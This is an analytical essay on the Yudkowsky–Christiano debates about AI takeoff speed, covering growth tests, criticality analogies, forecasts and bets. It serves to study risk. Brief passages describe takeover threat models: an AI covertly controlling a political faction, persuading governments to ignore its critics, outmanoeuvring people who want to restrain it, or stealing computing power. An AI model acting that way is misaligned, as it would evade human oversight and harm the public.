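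Finally, Yudkowsky did not see why output mattered. He imagined a group using an advanced text generator on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more housing. World output might then double in four years, and an AGI could still kill everyone afterwards. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that a world can pass the test without anyone having learned how to handle a dangerous AI.

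### Where the growth would come from

Christiano did not understand why Yudkowsky kept bringing up houses and healthcare. He thought these would grow late in any takeoff, fast or slow, and had little effect on anything else. He was thinking of growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some places might refuse to build these, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

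Cotra made a similar point about work that customers never see. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, for routine jobs. Regulators had not stopped either use, and she expected that they would not stop similar uses in hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Yudkowsky replied that the gains from dividing work among chips are limited. He considered Codex far more important, but he doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he said he could easily be wrong about this.

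Christiano expected hardware and software, including manufacturing and research, to make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI takes over its own improvement. He thought an outsider would value the companies involved far more highly than that share suggests. His scenario does not require most businesses to adopt AI. He estimated that Google was already 1% of the American economy, and he imagined Google and its peers making up 10–20%.

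Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He had never thought world output very relevant, partly because he guessed that having twice as much hardware would bring AGI forward by only about three months. (Christiano guessed about a year.) But if AI were doing much of the work in every stage of chip manufacturing, and nothing else were slowing production, that would be a bigger part of a runaway process than he usually imagined. In his example, computing capacity had been 2.5% of world output and its production quadrupled, so world output rose by only 10%.

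The quadrupling alone would add 7.5% to world output. Over four years, that is less than two percentage points of extra growth a year, and the test requires about fifteen. So both men could agree that something alarming was happening in the chip industry while the output-doubling test showed almost no sign of it.

Shulman took on the regulation argument later the same day. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he goes through the American economy sector by sector, looking for places where the law would allow large-scale automation:

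- Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars. Robotic factories are legal, and what limits them is the range of tasks that robots can do cheaply. Companies can also put new factories in friendly jurisdictions.
- Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels are worth around a trillion, and the law mostly permits machines to take orders and track stock.
- Finance is worth over a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management.
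- Software is worth nearly half a trillion, and hardly anyone regulates how companies write it.
- Warehouses and driving are each worth hundreds of billions. Regulators had been keen to permit self-driving cars once their accident rates matched those of human drivers.

He argued that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on the machine's advice and serve many more clients. He thought that large numbers of very charismatic chatbots, working as salespeople and coaching manual workers, would be enough to more than double output. He expected this even with strong Baumol effects, in which work that machines cannot speed up takes a growing share of spending.

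The list is a good answer to the claim that regulation blocks nearly everything, but it is less convincing as an argument for a doubling of output. Together, these sectors are worth several trillion dollars in an economy of over $20 trillion, so making their current work cheaper would not be enough to double output. The freed people and capital would have to quickly produce a great deal of something else.

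Yudkowsky complained that Shulman had left out the disasters. He said that if he had reasoned this way in early 2020, he would have predicted that some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories well ahead of approval and sell the vaccines at high prices. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He added that past growth figures already include a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI's impact would still be enormous after a historically typical discount. This reply is strong for ordinary growth but weaker for growth of 19% a year, because the world economy has never grown at anything like that rate and nobody knows how much its institutions would slow it.

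Shulman also expected a fast ending, with broadly human-level AGI leading to an intelligence explosion or the end of the world in less than a year. But he expected a lot of economic value to "leak out" earlier, from systems that made up for weaker general intelligence with huge amounts of experience.

### Danger before growth

Even if all this growth eventually comes, it may come too late to be a warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but perhaps different advances would cause each, and their effects would take different amounts of time to appear. He sees no reason to assume the two will arrive together.

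He gives several ways the point of no return could come before the world economy speeds up. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be able to secretly control a political faction, whereas speeding up the economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves instead of selling it. An AI also might not need to seize power. If it could persuade governments to ignore the small group of people worried about it, its position would improve over time.

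Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for anyone else to change the outcome. Yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. If a slow takeoff runs ten to a hundred times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, as Christiano suggested, those 150 years would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

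A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay disputed the example. World population growth had doubled from 0.09% to 0.18% a year by 1700, which the commenter took as a sign that things were already speeding up. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth should accelerate there first. But he thought most of his points would still hold with that measure.

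He proposed to define slow takeoff by five features of the period before the point of no return. There are smaller failures to learn from, the AI systems differ from one another, many people are alarmed, several projects are close to the front, and the world has become strange. He then described two scenarios in which these features and the output test disagree:

- Companies invent very profitable AI, everyone is alarmed and many projects compete, but it takes years for new technology to spread. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%. The takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fails the output test.
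- A government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres the people who want to restrain it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, long after anyone could have used the warning.

Kokotajlo considers his definition better even though it is harder to measure. He gave fast takeoff a probability of 70% on an intuitive definition, but about 85% on the output test. When someone suggested using the market value of AI companies, he agreed that it would be a much better measure than world output.

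His argument also counts against some of the ways Yudkowsky's side uses the test. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools that are not making everybody rich. A comment under *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out that evidence of economic bottlenecks is a reason to expect slow takeoff without much economic effect, not a sudden jump in what AI can do.

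### What the test could settle in advance

Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) avoids the problem of slow adoption by measuring the time between AI that *could* readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them. Laws against robot builders don't affect this measure. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power (hardware multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) as AI at the 20% mark. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's estimate of the time between the two as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A 10,000-fold increase over three years implies that effective computing power would grow about twentyfold a year. The drawback of this measure is that somebody has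 to judge what AI could do in jobs it isn't doing, whereas governments already publish output figures.

If AI caused world output to double in four years, and people were still in charge afterward, that would be strong evidence for Christiano. It would refute Yudkowsky's expectation that business continues as usual until shortly before the end. But it would not settle whether a later system could cross some threshold and overpower everyone. Yudkowsky said his model did not rule out AI producing even 10% growth, a figure they discussed betting on, though he agreed that this would sound much more like Christiano's story.

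Ordinary growth of 3–4% is much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky expects it until the world ends, but Christiano also expects it until takeoff begins, and Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come while it continues. The test could confirm Yudkowsky's view only after everyone was dead. During the debate, Christiano realised that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. This removed the easiest way to tell their views apart, because Christiano had mainly used money to judge whether an invention was important.

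With the eight-year version, the answer comes slightly earlier. If output on path A had grown 3.5% a year beforehand, it would complete an eight-year doubling at the end of year 5, one year before the four-year doubling.

The share of output that goes into chips, data centres and AI research is probably a better test than world output. Christiano expects a huge build-up there before AI takes over its own improvement, while Yudkowsky's story of a strange prototype in one laboratory doesn't need one. Statisticians could see the share rise from 2.5% to 10% long before world output had doubled. Yudkowsky could still keep his main claim after such a rise, because he thought inventors often make their breakthroughs away from where most of the money is going, and that the decisive AI could be a side project in a field already spending a trillion dollars.

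## The first system that can improve itself

Yudkowsky could disregard where most of the money was going because he expected AI to become decisive at a threshold, and an AI just below it might be worth little to anyone. Christiano's essay had said that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied on 14 September 2021, in *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

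In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to. A critical system is the first AI whose *k* exceeds 1 through its own work, so its improvements to itself lead to more and more improvements.

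### Just below one and just above it

Suppose someone makes one improvement to an AI, and every improvement leads to *k* more. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total number of improvements is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Total improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.999 more on average, the AI runs out of improvements after about a thousand. An AI with nearly the same design could average 1.001 and never run out. This is a good argument against assuming that gradual causes have gradual effects.

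But the totals leave out time. Each round of improvements is a generation, and the two cases take many generations to come apart:

| Generations | Size of the latest round at *k* = 0.999 | Size of the latest round at *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

After a thousand generations, the faster process is running at less than three times its original rate. Those generations take 19 years if each lasts a week, or six weeks if each lasts an hour. So the analogy shows that the two AIs end up in very different places, but not that they get there surprisingly quickly. A sudden takeoff requires either short generations or a *k* well above 1. At *k* = 2, ten generations are enough for a thousandfold increase.

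How *k* reaches 1 also matters. An AI below the threshold already multiplies whatever people contribute, by two at *k* = 0.5 and by ten at *k* = 0.9. If *k* rose from 0.5 by 0.1 each year, and generations were short, the multiplier would go from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 before the process could sustain itself without researchers. That looks a lot like what Christiano expects. Under the same formula, if one design change took *k* from 0.2 to 1.2, the multiplier would jump from 1.25 to infinity, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

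Yudkowsky used human history to turn the analogy into a time estimate. People went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale. He took the equivalent for AI to be a month, or possibly an hour. This assumes that the stages of AI development have roughly the same relative lengths as those of natural evolution, which Christiano had no reason to accept.

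### What happened in Chicago

Yudkowsky had used the nuclear example before, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which describes the first man-made critical reaction. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team produced it on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held *k* below 1 while the team pulled the last rod out a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value, because uranium gives off a trickle of neutrons by itself and the pile multiplied that trickle by 1/(1 − *k*), the formula above. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out by another foot and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. *k* reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

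Other accounts mostly agree. The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* gives the same *k* and the same 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53, and puts the power at about half a watt. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says the pile ran critical for only 4.5 minutes, at about the same power. The two times may measure different things, since a pile that doubles every two minutes is near its final power only in the last few minutes. The difference affects a claim in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The page describes a rise of about 16,000 times, which is fourteen doublings in 28 minutes. Over 4.5 minutes, the same rate of growth would give a rise of about five times.

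Yudkowsky has the history right, but the pile is an odd illustration of a threshold where behaviour changes completely, because it produced only half a watt after its neutron multiplication factor passed 1.

The reason, as Yudkowsky himself explains, is that about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. They come from fragments of split atoms that take time to decay, while the others, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. The pile's *k* was only 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone, so the reaction couldn't grow until the late ones arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given it a *k* of 1.0006, he writes, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

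At *k* = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. In Fermi's pile, the late neutrons stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. Without them, a generation would have lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the pile would have grown 1,200 times as fast at the same *k*. Even if that shorter generation time is off by a factor of ten, the pile would still have grown more than 100 times as fast.

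The pile therefore had two thresholds. The reaction sustains itself once *k* reaches 1, and it no longer has to wait for late neutrons once *k* reaches about 1.006. Fermi stopped about a tenth of the way from the first to the second.

Yudkowsky's counterpart to the second threshold is a "prompt critical" AI, which can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. It might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal much more computing power. An AI whose improvements depended on new factories or on experiments lasting months could be past *k* = 1 and still take months to double its abilities, so people would have time to notice and perhaps stop it. Whether takeoff is sudden depends less on whether AI can sustain its own improvement than on whether it can do so with software and existing hardware alone. Christiano took a similar view a week later. He was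 interested in whether the industries that make and power computers would grow explosively, but he thought the more central questions were how a "software-only singularity" would unfold and how much people would be spending when it began.

Two other differences between AI and uranium worry Yudkowsky. The first is that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that his pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody can do a calculation like that for AI. This is a reason to expect people to misjudge where the threshold is, but it doesn't tell us how fast AI will improve afterwards. The second is that an AI trying to gain resources may look for a way around any obstacle, while uranium doesn't push the control rod back out. This could also affect speed, because an AI held up by slow factories would have a motive to find improvements that don't need them.

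### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky uses the pile to introduce the question of how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. In a footnote, he says that he does not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. He then describes three possible answers to the question.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in *w* units of work might gain only the logarithm of *w*. With natural logarithms, 100 units of work would yield a gain of 4.61. Adding that gain to the original 100 units would raise the yield to 4.65, and repeating the process would add less than a thousandth of a unit. In this world, machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might exist but not be worth what they cost to run.

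In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it already is for the world economy. People reinvest what they discover and build, and output grows exponentially. Growth speeds up as AI gradually does more of the thinking, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

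In an "intelligence explosion", *k* for prompt returns is well above 1. Yudkowsky argues for this partly from the speed of hominid evolution. He also argues that human progress has compounded for thousands of years even though nobody could enlarge their own brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to progress much faster than people ever have.

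The combustion case shows that passing *k* = 1 is nothing new, since civilisation as a whole passed it long ago. It would be new for one system to do so without people, and with generations much shorter than a human career. The value of *k* also depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to 0.7 more improvements through the AI's own work and 0.4 more through the work of its users. The AI by itself has a *k* of 0.7, so its improvements die out, but together with its users it has a *k* of 1.1. Yudkowsky was mainly thinking about the AI by itself, and Christiano about all the people and machines working on AI.

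### Christiano's curve

On 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to express their disagreement as a graph. Christiano proposed considering how long any given AI would take to improve itself, without help, until it was vastly more capable. He expected this time to fall smoothly as the technology improved. He was not sure how quickly, but his natural guess, based on hardware and software progress at the time, was that it would halve each year.

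Here is how that might go, with invented dates:

| AI available at the start of | Time it would need alone | Takeoff complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 years | Start of 2034 |
| 2031 | 2 years | Start of 2033 |
| 2032 | 1 year | Start of 2033 |
| 2033 | 6 months | Middle of 2033 |
| 2034 | 3 months | Spring of 2034 |

The quickest route is to start in mid-2031 with an AI that needs about 17 months to improve itself. Nobody would leave the 2030 AI to do this, because people would build something better long before it finished. Starting in 2033 would be too late, because an earlier AI could already have finished. An AI able to take off in two hours would not exist until about 2044 on this curve, so it could not be first.

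Christiano had made the same point in the first debate. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He compared this with culture, which presumably overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast, not when culture had become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominid history that had happened. He did not think "as fast as the humans" had a clear meaning, because he didn't know what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure.

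In general, the quickest route starts with an AI whose takeoff would last about 1.44 times as long as the curve takes to halve. If the curve halved every month, the first takeoff would last about six weeks. For it to last two hours, the curve would have to halve every 83 minutes. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires the curve not only to be smooth but also to fall at something like the rate of ordinary technical progress.

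For the takeoff itself, Christiano returned to his series of shrinking doublings from the first debate (six months, three months and so on, adding up to a year). He now put a series of year-long doublings of AI output before it, for the period when people still do the research. By the end of the tenth shorter doubling, AI output is about a thousand times what it was when AI took over the research, and that last doubling has taken less than nine hours. Christiano's takeoff therefore also becomes extremely fast by the end, but it differs in starting with year-long doublings.

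The series depends on improvements not getting harder to find, an assumption neither man discussed in the exchange. Suppose instead that each doubling of AI output takes *m* times as much research as the one before, and doubles the rate of research. Then each doubling takes *m*/2 times as long as the last.

| *m* | Length of successive doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months … | 1 year |
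| 1.5 | 6 months, 4.5 months, 3.4 months … | 2 years |
| 2 | 6 months, 6 months, 6 months … | No end |
| 3 | 6 months, 9 months, 13.5 months … | No end, and slowing |

Progress accelerates only if *m* is below 2. That boundary matters at least as much as *k* = 1, because it separates Yudkowsky's combustion from his explosion. In principle, we can learn something about *m* from the period before takeoff. If AI output doubles every year while research effort grows by 50% a year, *m* is about 1.5. If effort has to double every year to keep the pace steady, *m* is 2, and handing the research over to AI would not set off a runaway process. Christiano expected spending on AI to grow enormously while progress stayed fairly steady, which is a possible problem for his series. But spending is a poor measure of research effort, because much of it goes on hardware.

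The series comes from a model in which AI research and human research simply add together, and Christiano did not present it as a full forecast. He thought it more likely that people and AI working together would be faster than AI alone, which would make progress speed up earlier and less abruptly. He also described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, in which earlier AI systems have had no effect on the physical economy and software improves rapidly before anything else changes, and called it "kind of unlikely but at least coherent".

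### From never to a finite time

Cotra did not think Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed much about how long takeoff itself would last. She recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours, if this happened during a runaway process, or in a couple of years, if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano basically expected it to take a couple of years. As she read them, Yudkowsky's view was "who knows" for anything from two hours to two years, while Christiano thought two years likely and ruled out two hours.

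Christiano agreed that he was "basically at 'no way'" on a two-hour takeoff, because an AI that could take off in two years would obviously come first. Yudkowsky accepted that the two-year AI would come first, but they disagreed about how much earlier. Christiano thought it would come years before the two-hour one, while Yudkowsky did not think it would clearly come even two years before.

Cotra asked whether this meant that the AI systems of 2021 already had some finite time to takeoff. She preferred to frame the question as how much it would cost to build a system that could take off within a given time, which might then have been quadrillions of dollars and falling. Christiano said that building such an AI would be a large engineering project, and that no one was attempting it because the result would be too slow to be useful. Yudkowsky did not believe that GPT-3 would ever take off, even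 if it had 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as long to think as the AI systems of thirty years later, or if someone spent a quadrillion dollars scaling it up. The others agreed about GPT-3. Cotra had been imagining a different design, and Christiano said that GPT-3 would just keep writing web pages. He distinguished being clever enough to take off quickly from being disposed to try. He accepted that an AI must meet some minimum before it makes sense to say that it is trying, but he thought this minimum was probably not hard to reach.

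Cotra then said that both men accept that the time to takeoff starts out infinite and at some point becomes finite, but that Yudkowsky expects it to drop to a fairly small number, while Christiano expects it to drop to a fairly large one and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

Cotra's diagnosis also clears up a misunderstanding from the week before. Christiano's essay claims that people could already build AI systems that would, given enough time, teach themselves to reach any level of ability, but that nobody bothers because these systems would be very slow. When Yudkowsky reached this passage on 14 September, he said he had no idea where the argument was going. Christiano's point was that if AI can reach the finite part of the curve while it still needs centuries, crossing the threshold is harmless, and the world has a long period in which to watch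 the time required fall.

Yudkowsky argued that the first finite number might instead be small because early AI is incomplete. He said that GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and that AI falls short of a human civilisation because it is less self-contained. Suppose improving an AI takes ten steps and the AI can do nine of them superbly. It can't improve itself alone, so its time to takeoff is infinite. Once someone supplies the tenth step, that time becomes very short, because the AI was already fast at the other nine. Christiano thought that being dumb was a much bigger limitation than failing to cover every case. If an AI can do all ten steps badly, its time to takeoff is finite from the start and falls as the AI gets better at each step.

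Which of these is more accurate is partly an empirical question about how AI fails at research. Yudkowsky also had thresholds other than criticality in mind. In the first debate he said the AI that ends the world might be the first to cross a multiplication factor of 1, the first that improves with more computing power, or the first to acquire "the real core of generality". Christiano called all of these models "bonkers" and offered to bet on it.

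### When people are the slow step

If an AI can do nine of ten equally long steps almost instantly and people do the tenth, research runs up to ten times as fast. AI research would therefore speed up dramatically before any AI could manage without people, which favours Christiano's view. He similarly argues in his essay that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will have been adding only a little to it. Yudkowsky replied that this was not a good description of how horses dropped out of transport or people out of playing Go.

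The objection is stronger where people are an obstacle. When Christiano predicted in the first debate that AI would double the speed of the entire field, Yudkowsky asked whether this included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant overall output, whatever the bottlenecks were. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck, the prediction could never come true. Christiano said that in that case he would have been wrong.

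If reviewing and approving results takes 60% of the time in each research project, even infinitely fast AI on the rest would speed research up by only two thirds, so Christiano's first doubling would never happen. If one laboratory then let the AI approve its own results, that limit would disappear at once.

Christiano conceded this possibility in general terms. He thought a hard takeoff "very likely" if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. The curve from earlier shows why. Suppose governments banned the use of AI in AI research from 2031, while people went on improving AI by hand at the same rate. If they lifted the ban at the start of 2036, takeoff would take about three weeks. If they lifted it in 2040, takeoff would take about a day and a half. The ban would have delayed takeoff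 by years and made it much more sudden.

A rule that slowed the improvement of AI itself would have less of this effect, because the time to takeoff would fall more slowly while the rule was in force. The risk comes from holding back only the use of AI in research while its abilities keep growing, which could also happen without a law. Yudkowsky did not think it would be surprising if the forerunners of a powerful prototype had never automated much AI research, either because they were bad at it or because large companies had not adopted them. Christiano's own model would give an abrupt takeoff in the second case, so his forecast depends partly on AI companies using their own products promptly. He has good reason to believe they will, since a company that didn't would fall behind, but smooth progress in the technology does not guarantee that companies will act this way.

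### Evidence from AI research itself

The obvious test of which man is right is how much AI speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this. He asked how one would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the numbers would capture the change in kind that many people said they felt. Christiano preferred to measure the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. He cited OpenAI's figures for a standard image-recognition test, where the computing power needed to train a program to a given level had halved in a little over a year (Christiano and colleagues). He guessed that the computing power needed for an AI to take off was falling more slowly than that. Yudkowsky had said this kind of graph would be "a cool thing to measure", but not obviously relevant to anything important.

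These figures are relevant to *m*, at least. Researchers who tracked both the fall in computing power and the effort behind it could estimate how quickly improvements are getting harder to find. They are much weaker evidence about a threshold, because they come from a period when people did whatever work the AI left undone.

The share of research work that AI does is another natural measure, but the speed-up is not proportional to it. If AI takes over half the work and people need as long as before for the other half, research goes at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. A company could therefore go from a small share to a majority without much acceleration, and then speed up a great deal as AI takes over the last few per cent. Davidson estimates that about three years separate AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks from AI that can automate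 all of them. Over those years the limit would rise from 1.25 times to infinity. The actual speed-up will be smaller, because AI takes time too, people have to check its work, and experiments still need computing power.

Figures that companies publish about themselves need extra caution. The company decides what counts as a piece of research, whether AI led it or merely helped, and who makes the judgement. AI may also do many tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, which raises its share of the work without speeding up anything that matters. Companies have reason to exaggerate to investors and perhaps to play things down to regulators. Outsiders would learn more from comparing similar teams on the same projects with and without AI, and from knowing how often a person had to step in.

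Large effects on science would not show that a critical system exists either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that meant five years, progress would be twenty times as fast as normal. A very large and cheap workforce of AI researchers could manage this without any system being critical, even if each improvement to AI led on average to fewer than one more.

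A more direct test of Cotra's diagnosis would be to give an AI a fixed amount of computing power, have it try to improve a smaller AI without human help, and see whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier. If the AI keeps getting stuck until a person steps in, its time to takeoff is still infinite as far as anyone can tell, and Yudkowsky could still be right that the first finite time will be short. If it makes slow but steady progress, and each new model progresses a little faster, that would match the curve Christiano described.

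## The forecasts both sides made and how they turned out

Christiano wanted forecasts that could be checked before anyone could run a test like that. On 14 September 2021, in *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he offered to record bets about 2025 and said he expected most of Yudkowsky's to be wrong. The two spent much of the next ten weeks looking for questions on which they would give different odds. They found few, and Christiano supplied most of the numbers.

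### Why they could hardly find a bet

Both men expected present trends to continue for the next few years, whatever they thought would happen afterwards. Both also followed the habits of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who usually start by extending the existing trend.

Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it, as Go had taken less time than chess. But he said that he and Christiano probably couldn't bet on this, because somebody would collect the past times, Christiano would extend the shrinking trend, and they would both make the same prediction.

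Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions were about the very end of AI development. Christiano thought it "very likely" that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and proposed a bet on it. Yudkowsky could win only if everyone died before such a year occurred. He also wanted to exclude any year in which output grew 10% because it was recovering from a pandemic.

Cotra suggested a way around this in a later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. They could pick a basket of benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems, and bet on how many would improve faster than expected from the models' size. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in a trend. He also thought developers aim at benchmarks, which keeps the scores on trend even when real ability departs from the trend. Christiano had meanwhile listed about ten quantities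 he would bet on and invited Yudkowsky to name any other. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know numbers" (Christiano and colleagues).

This answer is fair for any single number, since someone can expect many surprises without knowing where they will be. It is a weaker reason for rejecting the basket, which would have measured whether there were many surprises. One of the tests Cotra had in mind was MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems. In 2021 the best model solved about 7% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, had paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022, and they expected about 13%. Google's Minerva model reached 50%. Christiano never gave a figure for MATH, so nobody knows whether he would have lost, but Yudkowsky would have easily beaten the forecasters.

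### Who could claim AlphaGo and GPT-3

Christiano wanted bets partly because Yudkowsky kept claiming that past events had already settled the dispute. Commenting on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person it persuades had also believed Hanson in 2008 and "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano replied that nobody can say this about other people without having made a prediction themselves.

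Yudkowsky's record on AlphaGo was not much better than that of the people he was criticising. He recalled that superforecasters gave the program a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed. As the match approached, he became nervous and advised a friend to buy out of a bet, but only because he had stopped trusting the forecasters to know more than he did. AI also moved faster between 2015 and 2020 than he expected, and he counted this as a mistake. He would not have predicted the importance of the transformer, the 2017 network design on which GPT-3 is built.

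Yudkowsky could reasonably claim to have done better than Hanson, who had expected smoother progress and more specialised systems, but this did not show that he had done better than Christiano. Christiano argued that if he and Yudkowsky agreed on every question before the end of the world, neither could have the better record. Yudkowsky later softened his charge. He said that when he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning himself, it fitted the past poorly, and he could not see why it implied some things and not others.

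An argument about the roboticist Hans Moravec shows how hard it is to settle such claims afterwards. Yudkowsky praised Moravec for extending the trend in computing power correctly, but remembered him predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano remembered the date as about 2030. They looked up Moravec's 1988 book during the chat and found that each had remembered half of the forecast. Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 home computers to match them by 2030. Yudkowsky complained that people use such ambiguities to make the past look more predictable than it was. He was right, but that is also a good reason to write forecasts down in advance, as Christiano wanted.

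### EfficientZero

In the autumn Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that refuted Christiano's view. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. DeepMind's MuZero had needed 20 billion, or 200 million in a more data-efficient version that replayed past frames. Yudkowsky wrote in Christiano and Yudkowsky that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" in the part of AI research closest to AGI.

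The size of the jump depended on how one measured it:

| Comparison | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|
| Frames that EfficientZero and the economical MuZero used, ignoring how well each played | 2,000 times |
| Score relative to humans, against the previous best with the same 100,000 frames | About 2.8 times |
| Frames that the economical MuZero would need to play as well as EfficientZero | About 4 times |

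The last figure, a guess by the writer Gwern, is the most relevant of the three because it holds performance fixed. Christiano thought the true figure was probably somewhat higher. He guessed that the field had improved about fourfold one year, twofold the next and then fourfold again, which would put EfficientZero roughly on trend. He also pointed out that the paper combined several existing methods, that few people had been working on the problem, and that learning Atari games very quickly had almost no commercial value.

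Yudkowsky replied that if a neglected area of research can produce a large jump today, AGI might come from a neglected area too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on AGI not coming from such an area. He expected whatever leads to transformative AI to attract far more work than the language models of 2021 had, and he said he would be surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in useful robots.

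Karnofsky asked why the conversation had not stopped once the estimate fell to a fourfold gain over two years. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, because that was standard progress in software. On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence in Christiano's favour. Christiano agreed that the amount was small and that they would need many such cases.

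Yudkowsky also told Karnofsky that a tenfold gain in efficiency could start the final runaway, but that it was more likely to start when a previously impossible step became possible, though expensive. In his revised story, Google publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement, and another project adapts it so that an AI can keep learning while it acts, a change that would barely show up in efficiency figures.

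### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they gave different odds on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO is an annual contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In public comments in November 2021, after MIRI released their first debate, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or higher. Christiano started at 4% and went up to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He kept a separate forecast of 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

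In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that their systems had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, exactly the threshold for gold, with complete solutions to five of the six. IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers independently. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

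Yudkowsky was therefore closer, but the evidence for his view is modest. He gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did (16 ÷ 8), so it should double the odds in his favour:

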